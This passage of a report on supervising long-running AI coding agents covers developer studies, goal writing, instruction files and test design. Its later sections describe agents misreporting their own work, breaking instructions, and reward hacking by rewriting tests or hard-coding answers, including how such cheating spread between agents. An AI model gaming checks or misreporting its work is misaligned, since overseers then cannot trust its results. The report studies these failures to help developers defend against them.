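Much of that fragmentation comes from waiting. Pu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave*, interviewed 12 daily agent users at a large technology company about waits of 15 seconds to several minutes. The users couldn't predict how long a run would take, and one said it might be five seconds or an hour. Ten of the 12 often watched the agent to catch mistakes, and one stopped a run after seeing it look in the wrong folder. But they mostly found the agent's activity log hard to follow, and watching felt like wasted time. One often missed the end of a run even while watching for it.

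Leaving caused its own problems. Eleven of the 12 participants switched to other work, which often held their attention for longer than they intended, and seven turned to their phones or social media. Only four of the 12 were software engineers, so these counts may not hold for developers in general, but developers who have waited for a build to finish will recognise the problem.

The researchers also tested a side chat that let people ask questions and explore ideas while the main agent worked. In an experiment with 16 participants, it reduced switching to other things and made attention feel less fragmented, but people reported a higher mental workload.

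Another common response is to start a second agent. A developer in *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before* (2026) used to work on one problem at a time and now works on two or three while waiting for the AI to respond. The practice may be fairly new. *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (2025), which drew on 13 observations and 99 survey responses, found that experienced developers gave agents only a few tasks at a time and didn't let them run completely on their own.

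For *ParallelPilot*, Long, Shi and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 people at Microsoft who regularly run several coding sessions at once, half of them doctoral students on internships. The most common number of sessions was three. All 14 said that coordinating and monitoring the sessions took real effort. They forgot what they had asked each agent to do, and later found agents that had been waiting for an answer. They most often missed errors and requests for clarification, the signals that needed the fastest response. One participant, who ran five or six sessions, described answering the agents' questions almost constantly, and no longer had the breaks that waiting used to provide.

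Long and colleagues then built a tool that plans parallel work, keeps a log for each agent and shows on a dashboard which agent needs attention. Sixteen developers worked on one set of six small coding tasks with the tool and a similar set without it. They had 20 minutes for each set.

| Measure | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed, out of 6 | 4.19 | 5.69 |
| Most agents running at once | 2.31 | 3.25 |
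| Mental effort of tracking agents, 1–7 | 4.63 | 2.75 |
| Feeling of switching instead of progressing, 1–7 | 3.81 | 2.25 |
| Noticing when an agent finished or needed help, 1–7 | 3.63 | 6.19 |
| Feeling of control, 1–7 | 3.94 | 4.31 |

Every difference in the table except the last was statistically significant. The developers kept track of the agents more easily but didn't feel much more in control of them, and they were no more confident that their interventions had worked. There are also two reasons to be cautious about the gain in completed tasks. Participants didn't have to review or merge any code, so the experiment left out the stage that people discussed most in the Reddit threads. The tool also came with a video about how to supervise agents in parallel, so some of the benefit may have come from the advice.

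None of these studies directly measured how much control developers have over their own day, which is different from control over the agents. In NYU's *Google Developers Find That with AI, Judgment Is More Important Than JavaScript*, the computer scientist Julian Togelius argues that when you manage several agents, you are "not really in control of your own time" and end up with less agency. That is an opinion, but it fits the interviews, in which the agents largely determine when a person has to pay attention.

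In a larger survey, *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) questioned 203 developers who were using coding agents in August and September 2026. Most said that agents reduced their workload, yet many still found supervising them mentally demanding. The sample was not representative, as the researchers recruited through social media, referrals and a paid survey platform, and rejected nearly two-thirds of the submissions in quality checks. Still, it is the most recent of these surveys, and it covered agents rather than autocomplete. The autonomy people gave their agents also varied more between developers than between activities, so there may be no typical working day.

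Older research on automation found similar problems. Vella and Blincoe cite an experiment by Endsley and Kiris in which people were slower to take over when an automated decision aid failed, apparently because they had shifted from working on the problem to watching it. The automation also didn't reduce their reported workload. Bainbridge described a job reduced to monitoring as "very boring but very responsible". Vella and Blincoe argue that supervising an AI assistant is different, because engineers stay active and decide prompt by prompt what to delegate. That argument is reasonable for the tools of early 2025 but weaker for a standing goal, where the developer delegates once and may not touch the work again until the next day.

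Longer runs could also make the waiting easier, since developers are unlikely to sit and watch a job that will finish tomorrow. Another developer in *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before* leaves an agent working during meetings and reviews the results afterwards. Whether a standing goal frees up developers' time probably depends on how often the agent needs an answer from them.

### A two-day goal, as an illustration

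None of these studies followed a developer through a goal that ran for days, so the following example, including its times, is invented. It shows how the seven stages might fit together.

A developer at the online shop wants to replace the old code that calculates prices and discounts. On Tuesday, the developer plans with Claude Code from 9:00 to 11:30 and learns from its questions that nobody has decided how to round half a cent. The finished goal has three conditions: all existing tests pass, the old and new code give the same total for 50,000 past orders, and 95% of checkout requests finish in under 120 milliseconds.

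The agent starts at 11:30. The developer monitors it for 20 minutes and notices that it is measuring speed on an almost empty database, where any code would look fast. The developer stops the run, names the right database in the plan and restarts the goal at noon. During the afternoon, the developer fixes other bugs, checks on the agent twice for ten minutes each time, and goes home at 17:30.

At 1:00 the connection drops. Claude Code retries, fails and pauses the goal. The developer notices this at 8:30 on Wednesday and resumes the run. At 13:00 the evaluator marks all three conditions as met.

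In the first review, the developer finds that the tests pass, the totals match and the checkout is fast enough. But when the developer buys two discounted items in a browser and returns one, the shop refunds too much money. The comparison missed this error because all 50,000 orders were purchases. At 15:00 the developer spends ten minutes teaching the agent, telling it to correct the refund calculation and add a test for it. The agent takes 50 minutes. During the second review, the developer notices a confusing error message and rewrites it by hand, since describing the change would take longer than making it. By 17:00 the work is ready for a colleague to look at.

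The developer spends the last 15 minutes updating assets. The project's instruction file now specifies the database for speed tests and requires every price change to include a check of refunds. The developer also considers setting up a phone alert for paused goals, which would have saved more than seven hours of agent time but would have gone off at one in the morning. Over the two days, the agent has run for nearly 19 hours and the developer has spent nearly seven supervising it.

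## Writing a goal the agent can pursue

The refund bug in the pricing example got through because none of the developer's three conditions mentioned refunds. According to OpenAI, Codex uses the text of a goal as both the starting prompt and the criteria for completion. In Claude Code, the completion condition also serves as the first instruction. So if the developer leaves something out, the agent may neither work on it nor check for it at the end.

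### The six parts of a goal

OpenAI recommends that a goal define the outcome, the evidence that will prove it, the constraints (what must not get worse), the boundaries (which files, tools and data the agent may use), how the agent should choose its next attempt, and when it should stop because it is blocked.

In the checkout example, the developer starts with the wish "make the checkout faster". Saving one millisecond would satisfy it. Each row below adds a clause, and the second column, read from top to bottom, is the finished goal.

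| Part | Clause | What it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Get 95% of checkout requests to finish in under 120 milliseconds, | Stopping at 135 milliseconds because that is much better than 180 |
| Evidence | as measured by the checkout benchmark, | Declaring success because the new code ought to be faster |
| Constraints | with every correctness test still passing. | Stopping at 115 milliseconds with a failing test |
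| Boundaries | Change only the checkout service. | Rewriting the login system, which other teams depend on, to save a few milliseconds |
| Next attempt | After each try, write down the change, the result and the most promising next experiment. | Trying the same useless database index again six hours later |
| Blocked | If the benchmark won't run or you have no reasonable options left, stop and report what you tried, what you found and what you need. | Claiming success without a measurement, or spending the whole night on hopeless attempts |

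Small differences in wording matter. OpenAI's version of the boundaries lets the agent "use" the benchmark's test data and related tests as well as the checkout service. If "use" includes editing, the agent could reach 120 milliseconds by making the benchmark easier. It's safer to let the agent read the test data and tests but not change them.

The finished goal still sets no limit for the slowest 5% of requests, which could take ten seconds each. It also doesn't account for benchmark results that vary from run to run, such as 119 milliseconds followed by 123. OpenAI advises developers to say in the goal how the agent should handle an unreliable benchmark, and here the developer could require three passing runs in a row.

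OpenAI suggests that developers describe the job in ordinary language, ask Codex to draft the goal, and then tighten the draft. The last step needs a person most, because otherwise the agent sets the standard for its own work.

OpenAI supports this advice with examples but doesn't compare goals that have all six parts with goals that don't. The security firm Trail of Bits used Codex goals to look for bugs in heavily audited open-source software such as Rust and curl. Its *How we use /goal to find bugs in Patch the Planet* (2026) reports that good results depended on the right prompt, scope and number of outcomes per run. This gives the advice some support from users, but the project was run jointly with OpenAI, so it isn't independent evidence.

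### Too narrow or too broad

OpenAI points out that the goal "Fix the failing checkout test" may be too narrow, because the real fault could be in another package that the checkout depends on. "Improve the whole system" is too broad, because it doesn't limit what the agent works on and nobody can check whether the goal has been met. OpenAI's compromise is to ask the agent to make the whole checkout test suite pass without changing the behaviour that other programs rely on.

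It usually helps to specify the result and leave the method open. A developer who writes "add an index to the orders table" has already diagnosed a slow database. If the delay actually comes from the payment provider, the agent can complete that goal and customers will wait just as long. But an agent that has to find its own method spends tokens on dead ends, and it may choose a solution that the developer hates but forgot to forbid.

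The amount of work matters too. OpenAI's *Follow a goal* recommends a goal "bigger than one prompt but smaller than an open-ended backlog" and warns against lists of unrelated tasks. For a long job, it suggests a short progress log and checkpoints, each with a command that proves the agent has reached it. If the agent's status reports become vague, the developer should tighten the goal instead of adding one-off instructions.

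### Work that resists a stop condition

Migrations suit standing goals because the old program already defines the right behaviour. One of OpenAI's example goals moves a project to new technology and requires every screen to look exactly the same as before. Nobody can write an equivalent condition for a goal like "make the checkout look trustworthy". The agent can meet a developer's specifications for font size, contrast and number of buttons and still produce an ugly page.

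Maintainability is only partly measurable. Automatic checks can find duplicated code, unused code and functions that are too long, but whether a new colleague can safely change the discount rules next year depends on that colleague as well as on the code. OpenAI considers "Refactor this code" a weak goal unless the developer also defines the end state, the tests and the constraints. The difficulty of measuring maintainability may partly explain why Ronacher had good results with porting and performance work but not with code meant to last.

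Product direction is even harder to write into a goal, because the developer has to decide which outcome to want. One developer in the Reddit threads that Park and colleagues analysed called agents "great at executing, but pretty bad at preserving product direction over time".

A goal can still cover the measurable part of such work and leave the rest to a person. In an OpenAI example, Codex improves a set of prompts until they reach a target score, but stops early if further changes would need product or policy guidance. Similarly, a designer could ask for three checkout layouts that meet the accessibility rules, then choose one.

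### Planning practices from Reddit

The developers in those threads had found several ways to get their intentions into a plan before the agent started. Some had the agent question them. One would describe a feature, tell the agent to "grill" them about it, and answer until it had no more questions. In the pricing project, an obvious question would have been whether the new code also had to handle refunds.

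Others use two models to improve a plan. One developer had Claude write the plan and Codex criticise it, passing messages back and forth until they agreed. Another asked two models for separate plans, then had each add the best ideas from the other's. This is a good way to find gaps and weak assumptions, but agreement between the models doesn't prove that the plan is right, because both are working only from what the developer has told them about the goal.

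Developers also wrote down non-goals, such as parts of the program the agent must not start on or rewrite. One drew up a "change contract" that listed the files the agent could change, the expected behaviour and what it must not touch. Some supplied pseudocode or an example of the result they wanted. Many split the work into small units, each with its own end condition. One developer's template for an end condition was a single line: a particular test passes and nothing outside a particular file changes. Any work beyond that is by definition a digression.

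That last piece of advice conflicts with OpenAI's warning about narrow goals. If the fault is outside the permitted file, an agent that obeys the rule can't fix it. Tight limits make sense when the developer already knows roughly what the solution looks like, as with adding a field to a form. For an investigation, the developer has to let the agent edit other files, or at least read them and report what it finds.

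One developer reported that the whole job could run in a single pass if the architecture and testing plan were tight enough, but Park and colleagues didn't test any of these practices.

### What developers do in practice

Records of ordinary work look much less orderly. *Programming by Chat* (Tang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) analysed 11,579 sessions in which 899 developers used the AI assistants Cursor and GitHub Copilot inside their code editors. The developers saved these chats in public repositories between September 2024 and March 2026. A language model classified their 74,998 messages, sometimes giving one message several labels.

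Only 5.9% of messages asked for something new. Another 24.8% asked for changes to existing or unfinished code, 24.0% reported that something was broken, and 7.2% redirected an assistant whose code ran but didn't do what the developer meant. A typical correction was "Nope, still gray." First messages were about twice as long as later ones and more often included background information and rules. But developers mostly refined their requests as they went, which Tang and colleagues call progressive specification.

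The message counts are weaker evidence for this than they look. A developer who writes one excellent specification and then asks for five small adjustments also makes few requests for new code. A complete specification for changing an existing feature counts as a modification. And 58% of the sessions had three messages or fewer, which leaves little room for gradual refinement.

Most of the projects were also small. Two-thirds had a single contributor, and the median project had 15 saved changes, so detailed specifications may not have been worth writing. The researchers excluded 1,705 sessions with command-line agents such as Claude Code, partly because people give those agents larger tasks. The study is therefore good evidence about editor chats but much weaker evidence about standing goals.

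About 9% of the 4,864 editor sessions with at least four messages resembled work toward a standing goal. These sessions typically began with a substantial instruction, followed by a string of messages like "continue" and "go on".

It is hard to tell how many developers now write proper stop conditions. Lulla and colleagues found a goal or stop condition in only 55 of the 256 repositories they inspected for agent loops, but a goal that someone types into a terminal doesn't appear in a repository.

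### How agents depart from what developers want

In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, an overlapping team (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) collected 20,574 sessions, including 8,343 with command-line agents. They used GPT-5.4 to search for episodes in which a developer corrected the agent or objected to something it had done. A second pass removed almost half of the candidates because the conversation didn't support them, leaving 16,118 episodes. Two experts checked a sample of 200 and judged 93% to be genuine.

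The researchers sorted the episodes into seven categories. An episode could belong to more than one, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

| What the agent did | Example | All episodes | Editor | Command line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broke an explicit instruction | Turned a minimal database change into a full migration | 38.3% | 32.3% | 49.5% |
| Misread what the developer wanted | Built endless scrolling instead of numbered pages | 27.0% | 28.4% | 24.3% |
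| Misreported its own work | Announced a successful deployment that had failed | 22.6% | 20.4% | 26.7% |
| Wrote faulty code | Left the program unable to compile | 17.8% | 22.9% | 8.5% |
| Misdiagnosed the project | Blamed the cache for an error in one file | 11.6% | 12.8% | 9.3% |
| Went beyond the request | Changed code when asked only to explain it | 10.2% | 11.5% | 7.8% |
| Ran commands incorrectly | Used the wrong file path | 2.9% | 2.1% | 4.3% |

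These are shares of visible complaints, not of sessions, so they exclude faulty lines that developers quietly repaired. Developers can complain about a broken instruction only if they gave one, so those who state more rules will record more violations. The order of the table therefore doesn't prove that agents break instructions more often than they write bad code.

A carefully worded goal would probably prevent a good number of misunderstandings but leave most of the other complaints in place. The researchers, who used GPT-5.4 to assign causes, attributed only 15% of episodes to an unclear or incomplete instruction and 36% to the agent's failure to follow an instruction it had clearly received. They couldn't determine the cause in another 27%. Unclear instructions mattered most when the agent had misread the developer's intent, where they accounted for 44% of cases. These shares are rough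 because GPT-5.4 matched the experts' judgment only 72% of the time. Writing "don't touch the payment code" is worthwhile, but it doesn't guarantee that the agent will comply.

The number of episodes per developer message fell between February 2025 and April 2026, but broken instructions and false reports made up a growing share of those episodes. In 91% of the cases where the conversation showed that a problem had been resolved, the agent fixed it after the developer objected. Nobody is there to object during an overnight run. The data end in April 2026, just as Codex introduced goals, so they provide little direct evidence of how agents behave when pursuing one.

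### Can developers know what they want in advance?

Traditional software engineering puts the specification before the code. Tang and colleagues argue that the editor sessions reverse this order, because developers' corrections often contain requirements that nobody had stated before.

Developers couldn't have stated some of those requirements earlier. One had added a field to the server and needed the web page to match. Another asked to convert the program back to a library it had used before. People also discover preferences by looking at results. A shop owner may approve "show all delivery options before payment" and then change their mind after seeing eleven options on a phone.

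But the logs don't show whether the developer discovered a requirement along the way or just hadn't bothered to type it. In an editor chat, leaving things out is sensible, because a correction takes a few seconds. With a standing goal, the same correction might come the next morning, after the agent has built ten hours of work on the wrong assumption. Developers who specify little in a chat might specify a lot more when a mistake can waste that much work.

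So developers partly discover what they want, but they can do much of that before the long run starts. OpenAI suggests discussing what to build with Codex before asking it to set a goal. A developer could spend an afternoon on a rough prototype, show it to a few customers, settle the layout, and then give the agent a goal for the remaining work. Developers can also change the goal later. The Codex app lets them edit it, and Anthropic notes that setting a new goal in Claude Code replaces the active one.

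Written plans help only if somebody checks them. Many developers in the editor sessions asked the assistant to write planning documents. When the assistant writes a plan from a vague prompt, the developer has to check both that the plan matches what they want and that the code matches the plan.

### Lasting instruction files

Some instructions apply to every task, such as how to run the tests or how to store amounts of money. Developers put these in a file in the project folder, usually called AGENTS.md for Codex and many other agents, or CLAUDE.md for Claude Code. The agent reads it at the start of each session. More than 60,000 open-source repositories have one, but the evidence that these files help is mixed.

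*Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested four combinations of agent and model on 438 programming tasks. Compared with having no file, files written by a language model lowered the success rate by 0.5% on one set of tasks and 2% on the other. Files written by the projects' developers, available only for the second set, raised it by 2.4%. None of these changes was statistically significant, but the developers' files did significantly better than the generated ones. The generated files also raised costs by 20% to 23%, and the developers' files by up to 19%.

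The files changed how the agents worked. Agents used the package manager uv an average of 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and almost never otherwise. They also ran more tests and read more files, which cost money without solving more tasks. The files often included project overviews, but these didn't help agents find the relevant code sooner.

*On the Impact of AGENTS.md Files* (2026) found the opposite effect on effort. With an AGENTS.md file, agents ran for an average of 130 seconds instead of 163 and produced 20% fewer output tokens.

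A smaller experiment suggests how both results could be true. Khatri (2026), in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, ran Claude Code and Codex on up to 17 tasks from three projects. Giving the agent the whole file hardly changed the success rate, which went from 53% to 56% for Claude Code and from 59% to 57% for Codex, though the experiment was too small to rule out a moderate effect. One project's file warned that the full test suite took more than 20 minutes. With that file, Claude Code ran the suite less often and finished in almost a quarter less time. That comparison covers only five tasks, and Khatri found it after the fact. It fits the idea that a file saves effort when it contains something the agent would otherwise be slow to learn, and wastes effort when it repeats what the code already shows.

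These experiments also leave much of the purpose of such a file untested. A task counts as solved if the tests pass, and tests rarely check whether new code follows the team's conventions. Gloaguen and colleagues consider the files useful for unusual coding practices.

Instruction files tend to grow because developers add a rule after each mistake and seldom remove one. *Why Does CLAUDE.md Keep Growing?* (2026) warns that agents follow instructions less reliably as rules are added. *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (2026) found no detectable difference in compliance between files of 25 and 500 lines, but it tested a single trivial instruction, which is easier to follow than many competing ones. Compliance tended to fall as the agent wrote more code within a session, which is a concern for goals that run all night. The paper recommends hooks that repeat the rule during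 the run and automatic checks that enforce it.

An outdated instruction file can lead an agent to break working code. In *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, Xu and Wu (2026) built 40 small projects in which the instruction file required one convention and the existing code consistently used another. They asked Claude Code and Codex, with recent models, to add a feature. The agents followed the outdated file in 90.1% of their choices. Claude Code pointed out the conflict in 79 of 80 runs but usually followed the file anyway. Codex rewrote working code to match the file in 20 of 80 runs, and in 17 of those the project's original tests then failed.

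According to Xu and Wu, this happens because developers train models to give instructions priority over tool output, and the model receives the file as an instruction but the code as tool output. Adding one sentence to the user's personal instruction file largely reversed the result. The new sentence told the agent to "follow the conventions used in the existing code" when code and documentation disagree, and to report each conflict. Agents then followed the code in 91.4% of choices, and all the tests passed.

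The sentence works well when the code is up to date and the file isn't, which was true of every project in the experiment. But a team that has just decided to store prices in whole cents may have the new rule in the file and the old habit in most of the code. There, the sentence would be an instruction to keep copying the habit the team is trying to drop.

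## Building tests and checks that decide when the goal is met

A developer who writes code by hand makes hundreds of small judgments about whether it is right and never writes most of them down. When an agent works alone overnight, only the judgments that somebody has turned into checks can stop a bad result. The engineer André Lindenberg, one of the practitioners whom Lulla and colleagues reviewed, warns that a loop "satisfies the gate you wrote", regardless of what you meant the gate to achieve. In the pricing project, the agent got the refunds wrong but still passed its gate, a comparison of 50,000 purchases.

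Measuring the agent's work becomes a main part of the developer's job. Lindenberg argues that developers should design the verifier before the rest of the loop. A verifier is a test, benchmark, person or second model that judges the work independently of the agent that did it.

### What each kind of check catches

| Check | In the online shop | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
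| Test suite | Two discounted items must cost exactly $18 | Wrong results in cases somebody thought of, including regressions | Cases nobody thought of, such as refunds |
| Benchmark | 95% of checkout requests must finish in under 120 milliseconds | Slow code | Wrong results, and slowness in conditions the benchmark doesn't reproduce |
| Static analysis | A program scans the code without running it and finds a password left in a file | Known kinds of mistake, in every file | Tidy code that does the wrong thing |
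| Comparison with a reference program | The old and new pricing code must give the same total for each order | Any difference on the inputs tried | Faults the two programs share, and inputs nobody tried |
| Second model as judge | A model reads the changes and compares them with the goal | Things that are hard to test, such as a confusing error message | Faults that appear only when the code runs, and mistakes both models make |
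| Human trial | Somebody buys two items and returns one | Problems nobody predicted | Rare faults, and whatever the person has no time to try |

Test suites are the usual stop condition because they are easy to rerun and the agent can learn from a failure what to repair. They are weakest for new features, where the tests don't exist yet. If the same agent writes the feature and its tests, a misunderstanding about how to round half a cent will probably end up in both. In LoopsBench, Li and colleagues found that agents wrote few tests of their own, so "all tests pass" may be very easy to meet for the newest part of the program.

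A reference program can supply as many expected answers as the developer wants. A script could generate a million shopping baskets, including some with returned items or expired vouchers, and compare the old and new programs' totals for each. This would have caught the refund bug without anyone calculating refunds by hand. But a new version will also fail the comparison if it corrects a fault in the old one, such as incorrect rounding, so the developer has to list the allowed differences.

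Benchmarks are easy to satisfy in useless ways. An agent could store the answers for the benchmark's baskets and return them instantly, while real customers would wait as long as before. The correctness tests would still pass because the stored answers are correct.

### How much of the accepted work is right

Every check rejects some good work and accepts some bad work. A small calculation with invented numbers shows how much accepting bad work matters.

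Suppose an agent makes 1,000 attempts at various tasks and 600 of them are right. The check passes 98% of the right attempts, which is 588, and 20% of the wrong ones, which is 80. It accepts 668 attempts in total, and 588 of those are right, or 88%. In general, if $q$ is the share of attempts that are right, $a$ the share of right attempts that pass and $b$ the share of wrong attempts that pass, then the share of accepted work that is right is

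$$\frac{qa}{qa + (1-q)b}.$$

If the agent then learns what the check looks for and gets half of its wrong attempts through, the check accepts 788 attempts, of which only 75% are right. The pass rate rises from 67% to 79%, so a developer who looks only at passes would think the agent had improved.

| Situation | Right attempts that pass | Wrong attempts that pass | Accepted work that is right |
|---|---|---|---|
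| The original check | 98% | 20% | 88% |
| The agent gets half its wrong attempts through | 98% | 50% | 75% |
| A stricter check that also rejects more good work | 90% | 5% | 96% |
| Two independent checks, each like the original | 96% | 4% | 97% |

For an unattended agent, it is usually worth rejecting more good work in order to accept less bad work, because a wrong rejection means another attempt, while a wrong acceptance puts a fault into the program. The last row is optimistic because it assumes that the two checks are independent, which is rarely true. If neither the test suite nor the model judge checks refunds, adding the judge won't catch any more refund faults.

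The calculation also assumes that attempts are independent, so each has the same 60% chance of being right whatever happened before. If so, an agent can retry until the check passes and 88% of the accepted work will still be right. Real tasks don't fit this assumption, because an agent always gets some right and never gets others right, as METR found with GPT-5.

In the extreme case, the agent always succeeds on 60% of the tasks and always fails on the other 40%. Each wrong attempt again has a 20% chance of passing the check. If the loop allows ten attempts, about 89% of the tasks the agent can't do will eventually pass, and only 63% of the accepted work will be right. The check is then nearly worthless, although its error rates haven't changed. With a limit of three attempts, 75% of the accepted work would be right. Developers usually think of a cap on attempts as a way to save money, but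 it also reduces the number of wrong answers that get accepted.

### The C compiler that 16 agents wrote

The best-documented example of what it takes to build a strong verifier is an experiment that Anthropic published in February 2026. *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes how Carlini set 16 agents to write a compiler, a program that translates source code into instructions a processor can run. The goal was to compile the Linux kernel, the central part of the operating system and one of the largest C programs in wide use.

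Each agent ran in its own container, an isolated environment, and worked in an endless loop much like Ralph. No agent coordinated the others. To claim a task, an agent wrote a small file into a shared folder, and if two agents chose the same task, the version-control program forced one of them to pick another. Over two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, Claude Opus 4.6 read 2 billion tokens and wrote 140 million, which cost just under $20,000.

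The agents wrote a compiler of about 100,000 lines. It can build a working Linux 6.9 for three processor families, although it borrows some parts from an existing compiler. It passes 99% of the tests in most compiler test suites and compiles the game *Doom*.

Carlini spent most of the effort on the tests and the rest of the agents' environment. The verifier has to be "nearly perfect", Carlini writes, "otherwise Claude will solve the wrong problem". Carlini found good compiler test suites, wrote scripts that tried to build open-source packages, watched for the agents' mistakes and added tests for them. Near the end, the agents kept breaking old features whenever they added new ones. Carlini then added continuous integration, which automatically tests each change, and stricter rules to stop changes that broke existing code.

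Agents can divide up the hundreds of separate failures in a test suite, but the Linux kernel was effectively one giant test. All 16 agents ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote each other's fixes. Carlini then used GCC, an established compiler, as a reference. A new test compiled most of the kernel's files with GCC and a random selection with the agents' compiler. If the kernel worked, the fault wasn't in that selection. If it didn't, the test could narrow the search by compiling more of those files with GCC. Different agents could then fix bugs in different files. The test still missed some faults because certain pairs of files worked separately but failed together, and finding those pairs took another round of searching.

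Carlini also had to design the test output for agents with limited context windows. The tests printed only a few lines and sent the rest to a log, which put each error and its cause on one line so that an agent could search for it. Agents also can't tell how much time has passed, and would spend hours running tests if nothing stopped them, so Carlini included a fast option that ran only 1% or 10% of the tests. The sample stayed the same for each agent, so it could recognise a regression, but varied between agents so that together they covered all the tests.

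The compiler is weakest where passing the tests wasn't enough. Its output runs more slowly than GCC's, even with all of GCC's optimisations turned off. Carlini calls the compiler's own code reasonable but well below what an expert would write. On one processor family, Linux needs a small piece of start-up code that must fit into 32 kilobytes, and the agents' version was over 60. The compiler calls GCC for that part, which Carlini describes as cheating, but a test that only checks whether Linux starts would pass with or without GCC's help.

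Chris Lattner, an outside expert who created the Swift language and the LLVM compiler tools, also reviewed the code and was generally impressed, according to Willison (2026).

This is a vendor's demonstration, and a compiler is about as favourable a case as exists. People have been writing C compilers and tests for them for decades, so Carlini could build much of the verifier from existing tests. By contrast, an online shop has no public test suite for its discount rules. Carlini, a former penetration tester, is also uneasy about the outcome and warns that "it is easy to see tests pass and assume the job is done".

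### When agents game the check

Reward hacking means passing a check without doing what the check was meant to ensure. A coding agent can do this by rewriting a test, tampering with the grading program, or writing code that recognises the test's input and returns the expected answer. The most extensive recent evidence is Vaid's *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026), which reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents.

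Vaid gave the agents programming problems in which one visible test had a wrong expected answer, so every correct solution failed it. The instructions forbade changing the tests or writing special cases for them, and told agents to write "ABORT" and explain why if they couldn't complete the task. An honest agent could therefore either submit correct code that failed the test or report the problem. Most of the experiments used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, and 7% of its agents cheated when working alone.

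That rate rose when Vaid added one sentence stating that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. With the sentence, 30 of 68 agents cheated, compared with 4 of 68 without it. Both groups had been instructed not to cheat. This is a concern for anyone writing standing goals, because a stop condition like "work until all tests pass" conveys much the same information as the added sentence.

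Cheating also spread between agents. Vaid placed agents in teams with a shared record of their teammates' code, labelled "accepted" or "rejected". When the record contained an accepted cheat, 94% of the agents who saw it cheated too, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Labelling the cheat "rejected" reduced cheating but didn't stop it. In an experiment where an AI reviewer rejected almost every cheat, 59 of the 172 agents who saw the rejected code still cheated.

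A project's repository is a shared record of this kind. If one agent hard-codes an answer on Monday and the tests pass, an agent that reads the file on Tuesday sees a cheat that the project accepted. Vaid's results suggest removing such code promptly, although the experiments didn't test whether removal works. Adding a one-line note that an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced copying from 96% to 68%.

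Cheating could carry over to other work. After seeing an accepted cheat, 70% of agents cheated on a new problem in the same conversation, even though the record for that problem was empty, compared with 32% of agents that had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the previous agent's notes, the gap almost disappeared, at 39% against 32%. This supports starting again with an empty context window after an agent has cheated.

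These percentages don't measure how often agents cheat in ordinary work. Every problem had a test that only a cheat could pass, and in most of the experiments Vaid planted the first cheat. Real stop conditions are sometimes impossible to meet without cheating too, because developers write wrong tests and forget to update old ones, but nobody knows how often this happens.

Models also differed a lot. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated in these experiments, and when it could see that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. These results don't show that choosing the right vendor solves the problem. Vaid notes that Hu and colleagues (2026) found the reverse with earlier models, with Claude Opus 4.7 copying teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

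Developers can also address the cause. When Vaid added a note admitting that the test was faulty, copying fell from 86% to 44% in GPT-4.1 and from 61% to 32% in GPT-5.6 Terra, but only from 95% to 81% in Luna. Warnings from honest agents in the team's chat also reduced copying, but they worked much better before the system had accepted a cheat than afterwards. After one warning, 20% of agents copied an unlabelled cheat and 82% copied an accepted one. So if an agent reports that a test looks wrong, somebody should check it quickly, before another agent finds a way to pass it.

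### Separating the maker from the checker

According to Lulla and colleagues, the advice practitioners emphasise most about loops is to have one party do the work and another check it. Osmani says an independent verifier is why a developer "can walk away" from a running loop. In the checking instructions Cobus Greyling publishes for loops, the verifier rejects work by default, so the agent has to give reasons to accept it.

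Using a second agent as a checker doesn't guarantee an independent check. If both agents work in the same folder, the agent doing the work can edit the tests that the checker will run. If the checker reads only that agent's summary, it depends on that agent for its evidence. In Codex, the same model does the work and the completion audit.

LoopsBench uses a stricter arrangement, in which the agent can change files in only one container. At regular intervals, the benchmark copies the agent's code into a second container and runs the official tests there. An agent gains nothing by deleting a failing test from its own folder, because the official copy is in the second container. A team can get much the same protection by having its continuous integration system run a protected copy of the tests on every change.

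This stops the agent from editing the tests, but the agent can still read them, which is enough for the kind of cheating Vaid studied. If a visible test expects a basket of three shirts to cost $42, code that returns 42 for three shirts will pass, but it will fail a hidden test with four shirts. Vaid therefore recommends that a system label work as accepted only after it passes hidden tests.

An agent can't use hidden tests to find its mistakes because it never sees the results. A sensible compromise is to give the agent visible tests to work with and use hidden ones to decide whether to accept the result. The hidden tests should cover the same requirements with different examples. Otherwise, an agent that made an honest attempt may fail because of a rule it was never given.

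Hidden tests also become less useful as feedback reveals their answers to the agent. If a failing hidden test returns "expected 56, got 42" and the loop continues, the agent has one of the answers, and after 30 rounds it may have most of them. Running the hidden tests rarely and describing failures in general terms, such as "totals are wrong for larger baskets", is safer. A developer who has to reveal an example can move it to the visible set and write a new hidden test.

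### Checkers that approve without checking

One failure that practitioners report, according to Lulla and colleagues, is "verifier theater", in which a checker approves work without really checking it. The checker might be a model that can't run the program, or a test that calls the refund function but never checks the amount. The loop still looks well designed, because it has a maker, a checker and a log full of approvals. Such a check passes nearly all wrong attempts, so in the calculation above, the share of accepted work that is correct would be hardly higher than the 60% the agent started with.

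Very little is known about how often model judges make mistakes on code. In Vaid's experiment, the AI reviewer, which was also GPT-5.6 Luna, approved 1 of 172 cheats, an error rate of about 0.6%. With so few cases, the true rate could be as high as 3%. A reviewer that rejected everything would have approved no cheats, so the error rate means little without knowing what share of good work the reviewer rejected.

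A developer also shouldn't put 0.6% into the formula as the share of wrong work that a model judge will pass, because it isn't an error rate for ordinary bugs. Code that says "if the input is three shirts, return 42" looks suspicious to anyone who reads it, but the refund bug looked like normal code. To notice it, a reviewer would have had to know how the shop handles returns.

An agent may also become good at pleasing judges. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, thinks that GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November 2026, is very good at pursuing what an AI grader would rate highly, and that this may differ from what the user intended. This is one commentator's impression, but the behavior he describes would raise the 20% in the calculation to 50%.

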